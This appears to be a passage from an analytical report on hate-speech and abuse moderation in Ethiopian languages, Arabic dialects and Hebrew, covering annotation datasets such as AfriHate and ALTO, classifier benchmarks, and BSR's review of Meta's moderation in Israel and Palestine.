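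The annotators were nine native speakers, four women and five men, aged 22 to 48. They labelled each comment as abusive or not, and recorded its sentiment and topic. To measure agreement, the team had a second annotator label 900 of the comments. Kappa was 0.758 for abuse, 0.649 for sentiment and 0.603 for topic. The figure for abuse cannot be compared directly with the 0.46 for Tigrinya tweets in AfriHate, because the AfriHate annotators had to separate hate from abuse, which is harder than answering yes or no, and AfriHate used a different version of kappa.

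The 900 comments became the test set. The first two annotators disagreed on at least one of the three questions for 354 of them, and two additional experts chose the final labels for those. The 12,817 comments outside the test set have one label each, so a classifier trained on them learns partly from individual annotators' habits. When there is too little money or time to check everything, it is better for the test labels to be more reliable than the training labels, as they are here.

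The best classifier was TiRoBERTa, a small model trained only on Tigrinya text, with an F1 of 86.67 out of 100. It did better than the large commercial models in the test:

| Model | F1 without examples | F1 with a few labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.05 | 72.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 59.20 | 79.31 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.13 | 49.33 |

Claude's score rose by 20 points when the prompt included a few labeled comments, so even a little labeling by native speakers can help a lot. GPT-4o gained more from context, and reached 74.70 without examples when the prompt also included the title and a description of the video. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the comparison is weak evidence that TiRoBERTa would still win.

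TiRoBERTa scored an F1 of 86.67 on a test set in which half the comments were abusive. If its errors are evenly divided between abusive and other comments, it catches 87% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 13% of the rest. In a random sample of 1,000 comments, 143 of them abusive, it would correctly flag about 124 and wrongly flag about 114. Those flags could help a moderator decide what to read first, but they would be a bad basis for automatic removal.

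Abuse is also a broader category than hate speech. An insult to a singer and a call to kill an ethnic group get the same label, and Gaim and colleagues focused on overt abuse rather than implied prejudice. A classifier could therefore do well on their test and still miss many of the posts that matter most in a war.

Hate speech may be harder for language models to detect in Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya than in English. In *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested models on 1,000 comments in each of the three languages, half of them hateful. Accuracy ranged from 36.5% to 53.9%, when random guessing would average 50%, compared with 66.4% to 90.5% on English comments. GPT-4o found 86% of the hateful comments in English but 32% in Tigrinya, 21% in Amharic and 8% in Afan Oromo.

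This evidence deserves less weight than the Tigrinya benchmark. Two models have exactly the same four scores in Tigrinya, and again in English, which suggests a copying error in the results. An accuracy of 36.5% is also too far below chance to be bad luck, so something about the comments, the labels or the scoring must have caused it. Most of the models were small, and the researchers compressed some to fit their hardware, which hurt performance in the Ethiopian languages much more than in English.

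### What the platforms have not published

Outside researchers have to use substitutes because the platforms do not release the relevant figures. Chala examined the policies and transparency reports of Meta, X and TikTok. All three explain in detail what they prohibit and publish totals such as the number of posts removed. They do not publish error rates for Amharic, Afan Oromo or Tigrinya, comparisons with English, or the number of counterspeech posts they remove by mistake. They also generally do not say which Ethiopian languages have a classifier, where the training labels came from, or how many reviewers read each language.

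Removal counts do not measure a platform's error rate. A platform that removes 10,000 hateful posts in Amharic may have found nearly all of them or one in a hundred. To find out, it would have to take a random sample of Amharic posts, including those that nobody reported, and have several native speakers label them. The sample would need to be large because hateful posts are rare. If 5% of posts were hateful, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 hateful ones, enough for a rough estimate of recall, but if only one in 1,000 were, it would contain about two. A company can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from posts that its classifier scores as likely to be hateful and adjusting for that afterwards, but outsiders cannot do this without the company's scores.

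Companies can also start disclosing less. After its report on the second half of 2021, Twitter (now X) published no comparable report until September 2024. This gap covers most of the war's last year.

A Distributed AI Research Institute study, co-written by former content moderators, comes closer to the platforms' internal work. It found that the platforms "failed to adequately moderate genocidal content" during the war, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*. The researchers criticised the platforms for relying on superficial cultural knowledge and on skills in dominant languages. Former moderators' accounts are limited to posts that reached the review queue, so they cannot be used to count the posts that never did.

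### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in Ethiopia's Amhara region. In October 2021, a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that led the Tigrayan side in the war. Other users called him a "snake" and a threat to the Amhara. According to Gathimba, some complained that the posts would only warn him, and they urged readers to act quickly. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that his son, Abrham Meareg, says the posts falsely accused his father of supporting and funding militants and gave his university department and home address. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

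A better hate speech classifier might not have caught the most dangerous of these posts. A classifier could learn a familiar insult such as "snake" from labelled examples, but a post giving a man's name, his address and a claim that he funds a political party may contain no hateful words. To see the danger, a reader had to know that he was a Tigrayan living among people at war with Tigray's leaders, and what such an accusation could lead to. A moderator with local knowledge could have recognised the danger if they had seen the post in time.

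In December 2022, Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court, with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works to defend the constitution. Fisseha says that viral posts falsely called him an agent of the same party and that he can't safely return to Ethiopia. The three petitioners accuse Meta of failing to remove dangerous posts and of using algorithms that spread them further. Gathimba adds that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removal could reduce a measure of user interaction. If so, some of the harm came from how Facebook handled posts it had already found, which better detection would not fix.

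Meta has so far mainly argued that the case does not belong in Kenya. As in the moderators' cases, it said that it is not registered there. It also said that the dispute arises from Facebook's terms of service, and that under those terms the claimants should have sued in the United States. In response to the wider criticism, it has said that it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local knowledge. Some of those partners in Ethiopia complained that the company was complacent when they reported posts.

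On 3 April 2025, Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to strike out the case. He held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook posts were being reviewed in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition. Sama ended that work three months later. The judge also found that the case raised substantial constitutional questions and sent it to the chief justice, who appoints the panel of judges for such cases. Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA.

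The ruling settles where the claimants can sue but not whether Meta was at fault. They have since asked to add new evidence, and the court was due to hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026. By then, the truce that had ended the war four years earlier had collapsed. At a trial, the judges would have to decide whether Facebook's algorithms spread the posts about Meareg Amare and whether the company could have removed them in the three weeks before his death. Both answers depend on Meta's records, including those of when its systems or moderators first detected the posts.

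## Arabic dialects and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Many of the moderators who handled Arabic posts for Meta did not know the dialect, and their mistakes probably ended up in the training data for Meta's Arabic hostile speech classifier. Arabic should have been easier for Meta to moderate than Amharic or Afan Oromo, because in 2021 it was the third most common language on Facebook and Meta already had a classifier for it. In Hebrew, which has far fewer speakers, Meta's moderators understood the posts, but the company had no working classifier to find them.

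These gaps mattered in May 2021, when the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem set off protests, Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. That September, the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, called for an outside review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy with more than 300 member companies. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced the results a year later in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

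### What BSR could measure

BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the conflict, read internal material, and examined individual removals and account restrictions. It also analysed data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine, including decisions by both software and moderators. Chala and Global Witness had no such access when they studied Ethiopia. But Meta supplied the data, and BSR judged it not good enough to publish in detail. The review therefore contains no error rates, so outsiders can't check how large any difference between Arabic and Hebrew was.

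In both Arabic and Hebrew, BSR found wrongful removals and penalties, which it called "over-enforcement", and violations that Meta missed, which it called "under-enforcement". Arabic had more over-enforcement per user, while Hebrew seems to have had more under-enforcement. Meta also missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

The finding on Arabic is better supported than the one on Hebrew, because Meta had no measure of the violations it missed. But even the Arabic figure is adjusted only for the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine, and BSR had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules.

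### A classifier for Arabic but not Hebrew

Meta's systems detected possible violations at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations and to the Arabic classifier, which had no Hebrew counterpart.

Using a classifier in only one language can cause unequal errors even if moderators are equally accurate in both. Suppose that, with a classifier only for Arabic, moderators receive 50 posts for every 1,000 Arabic-speaking users and 10 for every 1,000 Hebrew-speaking users, and wrongly remove one post in ten. They would remove five harmless posts by the Arabic speakers and one by the Hebrew speakers. Hostile posts in Hebrew would stay online unless somebody reported them.

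### Moderators who did not know the dialect

Some Arabic dialects are so different that their speakers can't understand one another. Moroccan Arabic, for example, includes French and Berber words. BSR said one possible cause of over-enforcement was that Meta had not sent posts to moderators who knew the dialect. Facebook's internal documents from before the May 2021 conflict contain stronger evidence of this problem, though mostly for other dialects.

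In the article that TechCentral republished, Reuters reported that one of these documents described moderation in Arabic dialects as constantly "playing catch up" in several countries at risk of violence. Yemeni, Libyan and Gulf moderators were "either missing or have very low representation". The Associated Press article on Facebook's language gaps, also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cited another document that described moderators' knowledge of Iraqi Arabic as "close to non-existent", although Iraq had the region's highest volume of reported hate speech.

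The outsourcing firms did not sponsor work visas for their Arabic teams, which kept the annotator pool small because they could hire only people who already lived near their offices. In Casablanca, these were mostly Moroccans. Sama, by contrast, recruited moderators from other countries for its Nairobi office, and did so for languages with far fewer speakers than Arabic.

The Casablanca office said in a survey that it could handle "every dialect", but an internal document called this claim false. In one case, moderators wrongly flagged a set of Egyptian posts 90% of the time. According to another document, inoffensive Arabic posts had been flagged as terrorist content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist were harmless. It could also mean that moderators flagged 77% of all the harmless posts they saw, which would be far worse.

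Moderators who know a language can't help if posts in that language go to somebody else. Contractors in Ireland told Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook employee, that they relied on Google Translate because the company did not assign posts by language.

Facebook told the Associated Press that it had hired more staff who knew local dialects over the previous two years, but still had "more work to do" in Arabic. Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, wrote in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* that the company had large teams of native Arabic speakers who understood local contexts, including in Palestine. Both accounts can be true, since Meta could have employed Palestinian moderators and still sent many Palestinian posts to Moroccan moderators.

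### How a misread post trains a classifier

Suppose Palestinians use a certain phrase as a joke, but nine in ten moderators take it as a threat. If 1,000 joking posts with the phrase are spread evenly among the moderators, they will label about 900 "hostile". A classifier trained on these labels will learn to flag the phrase, including in posts that no moderator reads.

Testing might not reveal the mistake if the test labels came from the same moderators. A classifier that wrongly flagged every post with the phrase would still match 90% of their labels.

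The evidence for this chain of events is uneven:

- **Misreading the post:** internal documents record that moderators misjudged Egyptian posts. For Palestinian posts, BSR raised this only as a possibility.
- **Storing the decision as a label:** BSR stated as a fact that moderators' assessments formed the basis of the training data.
- **Repeating the mistake:** BSR inferred that the training data "likely" reproduced moderators' errors. It published no test of the classifier on different dialects.

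Palestinian Arabic is less common than some other dialects, which gave BSR another reason to expect poor results for it. A classifier would have fewer examples to learn from even if every label were right.

Appeals might correct some labels. Facebook reported in an internal document that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were mistakes. The error rate for all removals was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. A successful appeal cancels the penalty, but BSR didn't say whether Meta also corrects the label in its training data.

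Meta could measure the damage by having Palestinian moderators relabel a random sample of the training posts. It could then train one classifier on the old labels and another on the new ones, and compare the two classifiers on posts that Palestinians had labelled separately.

### Too few people for a crisis

On the busiest days of May 2021, moderators faced up to ten times the usual number of cases. Meta's staff told BSR there were too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle them. The company had also lost Hebrew speakers, both employees and outsourced moderators, in the weeks before.

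BSR expected moderators to make fewer mistakes in Hebrew, which is more standardised than Arabic. Most Hebrew speakers live in Israel, so a moderator who reads the language is also likely to know the local context. But this advantage helped little when few moderators were available and no classifier was finding posts for them.

BSR recommended that Meta work out how many moderators it needed on standby for each language, and where. Meta (2022) replied that recruiting and training people with the right language skills and cultural knowledge takes time that an emergency may not allow, which is a good reason to hire them before the next crisis.

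The shortage of language skills also affected the detection of antisemitism outside the region. BSR found that Meta lacked people who could read some of the languages in which antisemitic posts appeared, including small European languages. Meta also did not record which groups were targeted by hate speech, so it could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased.

### Rules on banned organisations

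Meta would have removed some Palestinian posts even if every moderator had understood them. It bans praise of groups it lists as dangerous, partly to comply with US law on terrorism. The list includes Hamas, which governed Gaza, and in 2021 the rules had no exception for praising Hamas as a government. A Gaza resident who thanked the authorities for repairing a road could therefore have broken the rules.

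BSR wrote that governments' lists of terrorist organisations focus disproportionately on Muslims, which makes Palestinians and other Arabic speakers more likely to break Meta's rules or be wrongly accused of breaking them. Civil-society groups told BSR that some violent Israeli extremist groups were missing from Meta's list.

These violations carried heavier penalties than hate speech did. Each violation added a "strike" to the user's account, and strikes could make an account harder to find or reduce the reach of its posts. Users who did not appeal a wrongful removal kept the strike.

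Some people changed how they wrote. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, avoided the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner", but Facebook still closed his account repeatedly. Others used an old form of Arabic script without dots, which got past Instagram's hate speech filters, according to the documents the Associated Press examined. People making threats can use the same script, so a filter that pushes journalists to write this way may also become worse at catching real violations.

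### The blocked hashtag

During the same crisis, Instagram hid posts with the hashtag #AlAqsa from its search results. People were using the hashtag to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered on 7 May.

Facebook said at the time that its algorithms had confused the mosque with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed group. BSR traced the block to an outsourced worker who had taken terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the group, and had added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta published the reason the next day.

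Anyone familiar with the region could have caught this error. BSR blamed a lack of oversight. Meta later required its own experts to approve new keywords, and in 2023 it said it knew of no similar mistake since.

### The Hebrew classifier after October 2023

Meta (2022) announced that it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. It warned that accuracy is harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because classifiers need large amounts of data. Meta (2023) marked BSR's recommendation on Hebrew classifiers as complete. 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital rights group, welcomed the classifier but urged Meta to carry out all of BSR's recommendations.

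On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, and the war in Gaza began. That month Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Intercept (2023). Meta had therefore called the work complete while comments, a large part of Instagram, had no Hebrew detection of this kind.

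The Intercept also found dozens of posts under a Hebrew hashtag that roughly meant "erase Gaza". The Intercept (2023) reported that in November Facebook approved test advertisements that 7amleh had submitted to check Facebook's screening. The approvals are only weak evidence about the classifier, as with the Amharic advertisements in Ethiopia. Neither finding shows what share of hostile Hebrew posts Meta missed.

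### A lower threshold for Palestinians

Meta also made its filters stricter in October 2023 to slow a surge of hateful comments. Its systems normally suppressed a comment only if they were at least 80% confident it was hostile. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta cut this threshold to 25% for the Palestinian market, according to an article shared by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

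If the confidence scores were accurate, one in five comments that just reached the old threshold would be harmless, compared with three in four at the new one. The harmless share of all suppressed comments would be lower, because many would score well above the threshold. But BSR had warned that the classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, which means Meta lowered the threshold where the scores were likely to be least reliable.

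Users noticed that Instagram was hiding comments with the Palestinian flag emoji. Meta said it had no policy specific to the emoji. A classifier could still have hidden the comments automatically, because it may associate an emoji with hostility if the emoji often appears in comments labelled hostile. With a threshold of 25%, that association could be enough to hide a harmless comment.

Meta intended the change to be temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, according to an Oversight Board decision reproduced by CYRILLA. The decision concerned a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. To limit the harm from mistakes, Meta withheld account strikes when its software removed posts for matching images or videos it had stored as violations.

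Human Rights Watch (2023) described a pattern of Meta wrongly removing peaceful content in support of Palestinians. It blamed Meta's policies, inconsistent enforcement and too much reliance on automation. These cases show that the mistakes continued, but not how common they were or how many came from a misunderstood dialect.

In its account of the period, Meta (2024) said it had improved how it assigned Arabic posts and increased moderation resources for Hebrew, but it gave no numbers for either.

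### Dialect routing

Meta took more than two years to build a system for matching posts to moderators by dialect. In 2022 it was testing options. In 2023 it said a study of two years of data had shown that matching by dialect would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. But it said this required "a fundamental change in our systems".

The system started in November 2024. It identifies the dialect of a post and gives priority to moderators who are likely to understand it. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) said it expected fewer errors and a better response to sudden increases in violating posts. It published no error rates from before or after the change.

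Routing can work only if Meta employs somebody who knows the dialect. If Meta still lacks Yemeni moderators, the software may identify a post as Yemeni when there is no suitable moderator to review it. Meta hasn't published the number of moderators for each dialect. Routing also doesn't help when software removes a post without a moderator's review, and it doesn't correct old labels. But routing should gradually improve the classifier if Meta retrains the classifier on the new decisions.

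BSR had also recommended that Meta assess whether to build a classifier for specific Arabic dialects. Meta studied this and chose to add software that identifies dialects. The software helps send a post to the right moderator, but it doesn't determine whether a Palestinian phrase is a threat.

### What Meta finished and dropped

By June 2025, Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress. It had decided to take no further action on the other four.

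| Problem that BSR raised | What Meta did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No working Hebrew classifier | Launched one by September 2022 | Complete |
| Arabic posts sent to the wrong moderators | Started dialect routing in November 2024 | Complete |
| Too few moderators for a crisis | Reassigned Arabic posts and added Hebrew resources after October 2023 | Complete |
| Broad ban on praising listed groups | Narrowed the ban and changed the penalties in 2024 | Complete |
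| Unchecked additions to blocklists | Required approval by internal experts | Complete |
| No count of removals requested by governments | Was still building a way to record them | In progress |
| No count of hate speech by target | Tested a possible method, then stopped | Dropped |
| Vague explanations for some strikes | Gave more detail for many violations, then stopped | Dropped |

The new rules on banned organisations forbid "glorification" instead of "praise" and allow more discussion of political topics such as elections and peace agreements. When a post makes an unclear reference to the ideology or attacks of one of the most dangerous groups, Meta removes it without giving the user a strike, so a misreading harms the user less.

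The other two dropped recommendations were to publish more of the guidance that moderators use and to fund research on counterterrorism law. Meta said it ended its work on counting hate speech by target because of limited resources and other priorities. Without that count, it can't say whether hate speech against Jews, Muslims or Arabs has become more or less common.

In October 2024, shortly before dialect routing began, 12 civil-society groups complained that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine and too little incitement in Hebrew. Their letter, published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), asked for the accuracy, precision and recall of the Hebrew classifier. Meta's final update contains none of these figures. Meta has said it runs a "robust accuracy program" covering decisions by software and moderators in Arabic, so it probably has some relevant data. 7amleh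 has also called on Meta to remove biased datasets from training, which would address the possible dialect errors directly.

### Intent and government requests

BSR found no evidence that Meta or individual employees had meant to harm either side, but it concluded that Meta's policies and practices had caused "unintentional bias" against Palestinians and Arabic speakers. Dozens of civil-society groups welcomed the review but objected to that term in a statement published by Human Rights Watch. They argued that the bias became intentional when Meta failed to act after years of warnings.

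BSR and the civil-society groups mean different things by intent. BSR looked for hostility towards a group, while the civil-society groups consider it enough that Meta knew about the harm and let it continue. The internal documents support the claim that Meta knew, at least about Arabic dialects, but they don't show that it wanted Palestinians to lose more posts. Meta stated in each of its replies that responding to BSR's recommendations did not mean accepting BSR's findings.

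The groups also wrote that Israel's cyber unit sends Meta tens of thousands of removal requests a year, and that Meta had historically complied with about 90% of them. In a reply to other allegations, Meta (2025) said it doesn't remove posts simply because a government asks, and first checks whether they break its rules. It added that it was the only company to have commissioned and published an outside human rights review on Israel and Palestine.

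A compliance rate of 90% could mean that most of the reported posts broke the rules or that Meta complied too readily. Independent moderators could determine which by judging a sample of the posts without knowing who had reported them. Like mass reporting in Ethiopia, such requests could also skew a classifier's training data, but BSR did not examine whether this happened.

### Higher thresholds since 2025

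Since a broader change to moderation in January 2025, Meta's automated systems have concentrated on illegal content and the most serious violations. Meta usually waits for a user's report before acting on less serious violations, according to its *Human rights report* (2026). It also generally requires much higher confidence before its systems remove a post.

This should reduce over-flagging in Arabic, but it will probably leave more hostile posts online, particularly where few people report them. It may not fix errors caused by dialect. If thousands of training labels mark a Palestinian joke as a threat, the classifier may label the next such joke a threat with 95% confidence.

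## Native speakers recruited by researchers and civil-society groups

Meta's dialect routing can only choose among moderators whom Meta's contractors already employ. A project with no such workforce can find native speakers first and then build the dataset with them. Muhammad and colleagues did this for AfriHate, a collection of tweets in 15 African languages. Meedan, a technology non-profit, did it for ALTO, a collection of posts in Levantine Arabic, Swahili and African French labelled for abuse of women. Both collections contain social media posts rather than requests to a chatbot.

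### A crowd platform and 579 workers

Mechanical Turk and Prolific had no annotators for African languages, but some members of the AfriHate team had already tried a platform that had Amharic speakers. *The 5Js in Ethiopia* (Ayele, Belay and colleagues, 2022) describes how they used Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform from the Russian company Yandex, to label 5,400 Amharic tweets from five Junes marked by political violence.

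Toloka lets clients choose workers by language, and the team opened the task to Amharic speakers anywhere. Of the 579 people who took part, 207 were in Ethiopia, 197 in Pakistan and 65 in the United States. The team suspected that many were running the tweets through Google Translate or picking labels without reading the tweets, and it banned 154 of them.

After two batches, the team restricted the task to people in Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, and nobody started it in two days. When the team reopened the task to Amharic speakers everywhere, workers finished it in an hour and a half. The team tried the restriction again and got the same result.

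Each task contained 15 tweets, one of which was a control with a known answer. But in one batch, the average worker completed only two or three tasks, so the team had only two or three control answers for judging that worker's accuracy. Workers earned 10 cents per task and took about five minutes on each, so they made roughly $1.16 an hour, less than Sama's labellers took home on the OpenAI project.

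Agreement among the three workers assigned to each tweet had a kappa of 0.34, and on 801 tweets they chose three different labels. Understanding some tweets required knowledge that translation software doesn't supply. One said that scattered flour was coming back as a storm, an allusion to Tigrayan forces that had captured territory after the government announced their destruction. In other cases, all three workers marked a harmless tweet as hateful.

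Toloka paid for the study, as Ayele, Belay and colleagues (2022) disclose in a shorter account, so the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the platform's faults. But low pay and minimal training may have contributed to the poor results, so the experiment doesn't show that a crowd platform would fail if it paid well and tested people's Amharic first.

The group then selected its own annotators. In *Exploring Amharic Hate Speech Data Collection and Classification Approaches*, two native speakers labelled each of about 15,100 tweets and a third person decided the gold labels. Before starting work on *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), annotators read guidelines, had practical training, labelled test tweets alone and then reviewed their answers together.

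### Language leads and local keywords

For AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues recruited and trained native speakers of each of the 15 languages. They also recruited a native speaker to lead the work in each language and take responsibility for the quality of its labels. The leads matter because no manager can read all 15 languages. A Hausa lead can notice that an annotator has mistaken a friendly *aboki* for an insult, while a manager who doesn't know Hausa can see only that two labels differ.

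Native speakers also influenced which tweets the annotators saw by editing word lists from two existing collections, Hatebase and PeaceTech Lab, and suggesting words of their own. The resulting lists ranged from 36 keywords for Swahili to 626 for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A short list is more likely to miss kinds of abuse that its compilers didn't think of.

For Kinyarwanda and for Twi, a language of Ghana, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand. They searched for keywords and looked through the accounts of public figures who often posted hateful or abusive messages. This method finds harmful tweets efficiently, but a classifier trained on them may learn the habits of a few prominent people. For Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin, the team also relabelled tweets from older datasets so that all the labels followed the same definitions.

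The finished collection has 90,437 tweets posted between 2012 and 2023. The team gathered them through a free service that let academics download up to 10 million tweets a month. Twitter has since withdrawn that service, so another team could not repeat the work the same way.

The number of annotators differed between languages:

| Language | People in the pool | Annotators per tweet | Earlier selection round | Kappa |
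|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.81 |
| isiZulu | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.81 |
| Hausa | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Twi | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Yorùbá | 4 | 4 | No | 0.68 |
| Amharic | 11 | 4 | No | 0.63 |
| Swahili | 5 | 3 | No | 0.55 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 4 | No | 0.46 |
| Somali | 7 | 4 | No | 0.46 |

In languages with three annotators, each person labelled every tweet because each tweet needed three annotators. Each Hausa annotator therefore labelled all 6,644 tweets, while Amharic annotators labelled about 1,800 each on average. The three Hausa annotators also labelled the test tweets, so a classifier's Hausa score measures how well it matches those three people's judgments.

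### Why a selection round raises agreement

Small pools tend to show higher agreement in the table, but their size may not be the reason. The smallest pools belong mostly to languages with an earlier selection round for tweets that looked hateful or abusive. Kappa averaged 0.74 in languages with that round and 0.57 in those without it. These averages leave out Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, which the AfriHate paper seems to swap between its tables.

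A person who skims hundreds of tweets for abuse tends to pick obvious insults and pass over sarcasm and veiled threats. Annotators who then label the chosen tweets have fewer hard cases to disagree about, so their agreement score (kappa) rises even if they are no better at judging such cases.

The team also counted the earlier choice as a vote. With only three Hausa annotators, the person who picked a tweet probably labelled it again later, so their opinion counted twice. For example, if three annotators agree on 75% of pairs, kappa is 0.63. Adding a fourth label that always repeats one annotator's answer raises agreement to 79% and kappa to 0.69, although the three people agree no more than before.

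Muhammad and colleagues don't specify whether their kappa counts the earlier choice as a vote, and including it would not always raise the score. About 60% of the tweets in the finished Hausa dataset are labeled neutral. If someone had picked many of these as harmful, the extra vote would conflict with the other three and lower agreement. The vote also makes a gold label look more secure than it is when two annotators call a tweet abusive, one calls it neutral, and the picker's vote is added to the majority.

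Selection can also make one label dominate. In the Twi set, 84% of the tweets are abusive. Two people who labelled tweets at random, in the same proportions as the gold labels, would agree 72% of the time. Their score on the team's measure, free-marginal kappa, would be 0.58, because it is calculated as if guessing produced agreement only one time in three.

A version of kappa that accounts for each label's share of the data changes the ranking. With those shares estimated from the gold labels, kappa falls from 0.75 to about 0.40 for Twi and from 0.46 to about 0.37 for Tigrinya, but stays at about 0.80 for Kinyarwanda. The original difference between Twi and Tigrinya therefore comes mostly from the mix of labels, while the Kinyarwanda annotators did agree more than the other two groups.

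The Amharic figure also barely changes, at about 0.62. This is well above the Toloka workers' figure of 0.34, which already allowed for the share of each label. Training probably explains much of the difference, but may not explain all of it, because the two projects used different tweets and slightly different labels.

### Detection with few hateful examples

The best AfriHate classifier was AfroXLMR-76L, a language model for 76 African languages that the team trained further on the tweets. Its F1 averaged 78.16 out of 100 when the team trained it on all the AfriHate languages together and 76.45 when they trained it on one language at a time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged about 71 with 20 labelled tweets in the prompt and a little over 60 with none. Much stronger models have since appeared, so this comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

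The averages hide poor results on rare labels. Muhammad and colleagues reported separate scores for each label in one run. If the three labels count equally, the classifier averages about 74 in that run and GPT-4o about 68. The classifier averages 59 in Yorùbá because it scored above 80 on abusive and neutral tweets but only 11.76 on hateful ones.

The Yorùbá set has 150 hateful tweets. The team put at least 100 tweets with each label into every test set, leaving at most 50 hateful Yorùbá tweets for training and tuning. If at least half of the tweets the classifier flagged as hateful were hateful, it found only six or seven of every 100 hateful tweets. GPT-4o scored 53.01 on the same label, since it could draw on its earlier training and needed only a few examples in the prompt.

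But the number of examples doesn't explain everything. The isiZulu data had 147 hateful tweets, slightly fewer than the Yorùbá data, yet the same classifier scored 79.55 on them. It scored only 32.94 on the 388 Somali ones. One possible reason is that hateful tweets are more varied in some languages than in others. Annotators recorded whom each hateful tweet attacked, and 95% of the isiZulu targets were ethnic, compared with 41% of the Yorùbá ones. One isiZulu tweet uses a slur for foreigners and warns people with dark skin to stay away from Durban. A classifier may learn a recurring slur from a few dozen tweets but need many more to recognise attacks on different groups in different words.

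Examples in other languages can help too. Training on all the languages together raised the isiZulu hate score from 68.79 to 79.55 but lowered the Hausa score from 80.45 to 72.83. A team with few hateful examples should therefore test both methods in its own language, using more than one run to see how much of any change is due to chance.

Even a fairly good classifier leaves moderators with many posts to review. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian tweets that supplied part of AfriHate's Pidgin data, estimates that moderators would have to review about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to deal with 60% of the hateful content. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and want native or near-native speakers to check the flags.

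### Women recruited through partner organisations

AfriHate has few tweets that attack people for their gender. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, wanted to detect this kind of abuse, including sexual harassment, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them). They could not use AfriHate's Swahili tweets because the public version did not label the target of each tweet. A random sample would not have helped much either. They note that another dataset of 45,000 Kenyan posts contained only 17 examples of such abuse.

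Meedan worked with three organisations already familiar with online abuse: the Jordan Open Source Association, the Kenyan digital policy network KICTANet, and Brain Builders Youth Development Initiative in Nigeria, which runs the HerSafeSpace programme. The partners ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger, where people could forward abuse they had seen. Some regions sent few tips, so the partners also drew up keywords. Without Twitter's free academic service, the researchers typed the keywords into X's search bar and used a script to save the posts as they scrolled.

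Local groups can recognise abuse that looks harmless to an outsider. Meedan's *Detecting tech-facilitated gender-based violence in Swahili, Levantine Arabic, and African French* describes a Kenyan post that compared a woman blowing smoke to an old Mitsubishi truck. The post included a type of number plate common in the 1960s to suggest that she was too old to marry. During Kenya's 2024 protests, the word *asalimiwe* ("let them be greeted") became a call to publish someone's phone number or address. People first used it against politicians and later against women.

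Zhang and colleagues recruited only women who were native speakers. Each was a member or consultant of a partner organisation, or a researcher on the study. Two annotators labelled each post, and an expert who had researched gendered disinformation settled disagreements. Annotators first decided whether a post was about women or other vulnerable gender or sexual identities, then whether it was harmful and in what way.

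Meedan's *Can machine learning help stop gender-based violence online?* (2026) reports that the project's initial definitions, taken mostly from Western research, missed some local slurs and coded expressions. The researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches and revised the guidelines. The group decided that a post insulting a man with a slur for women is about gender but usually isn't violence against women, and relabelled the earlier examples.

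| Language | Posts labelled | Women in the pool | Agreement on whether a post is about gender | Agreement on the broad type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 954 | 3, from Jordan and Lebanon | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Swahili | 1,042 | 4, from Kenya | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| African French | 1,026 | 2, from Benin and Nigeria | 0.66 | 0.53 |

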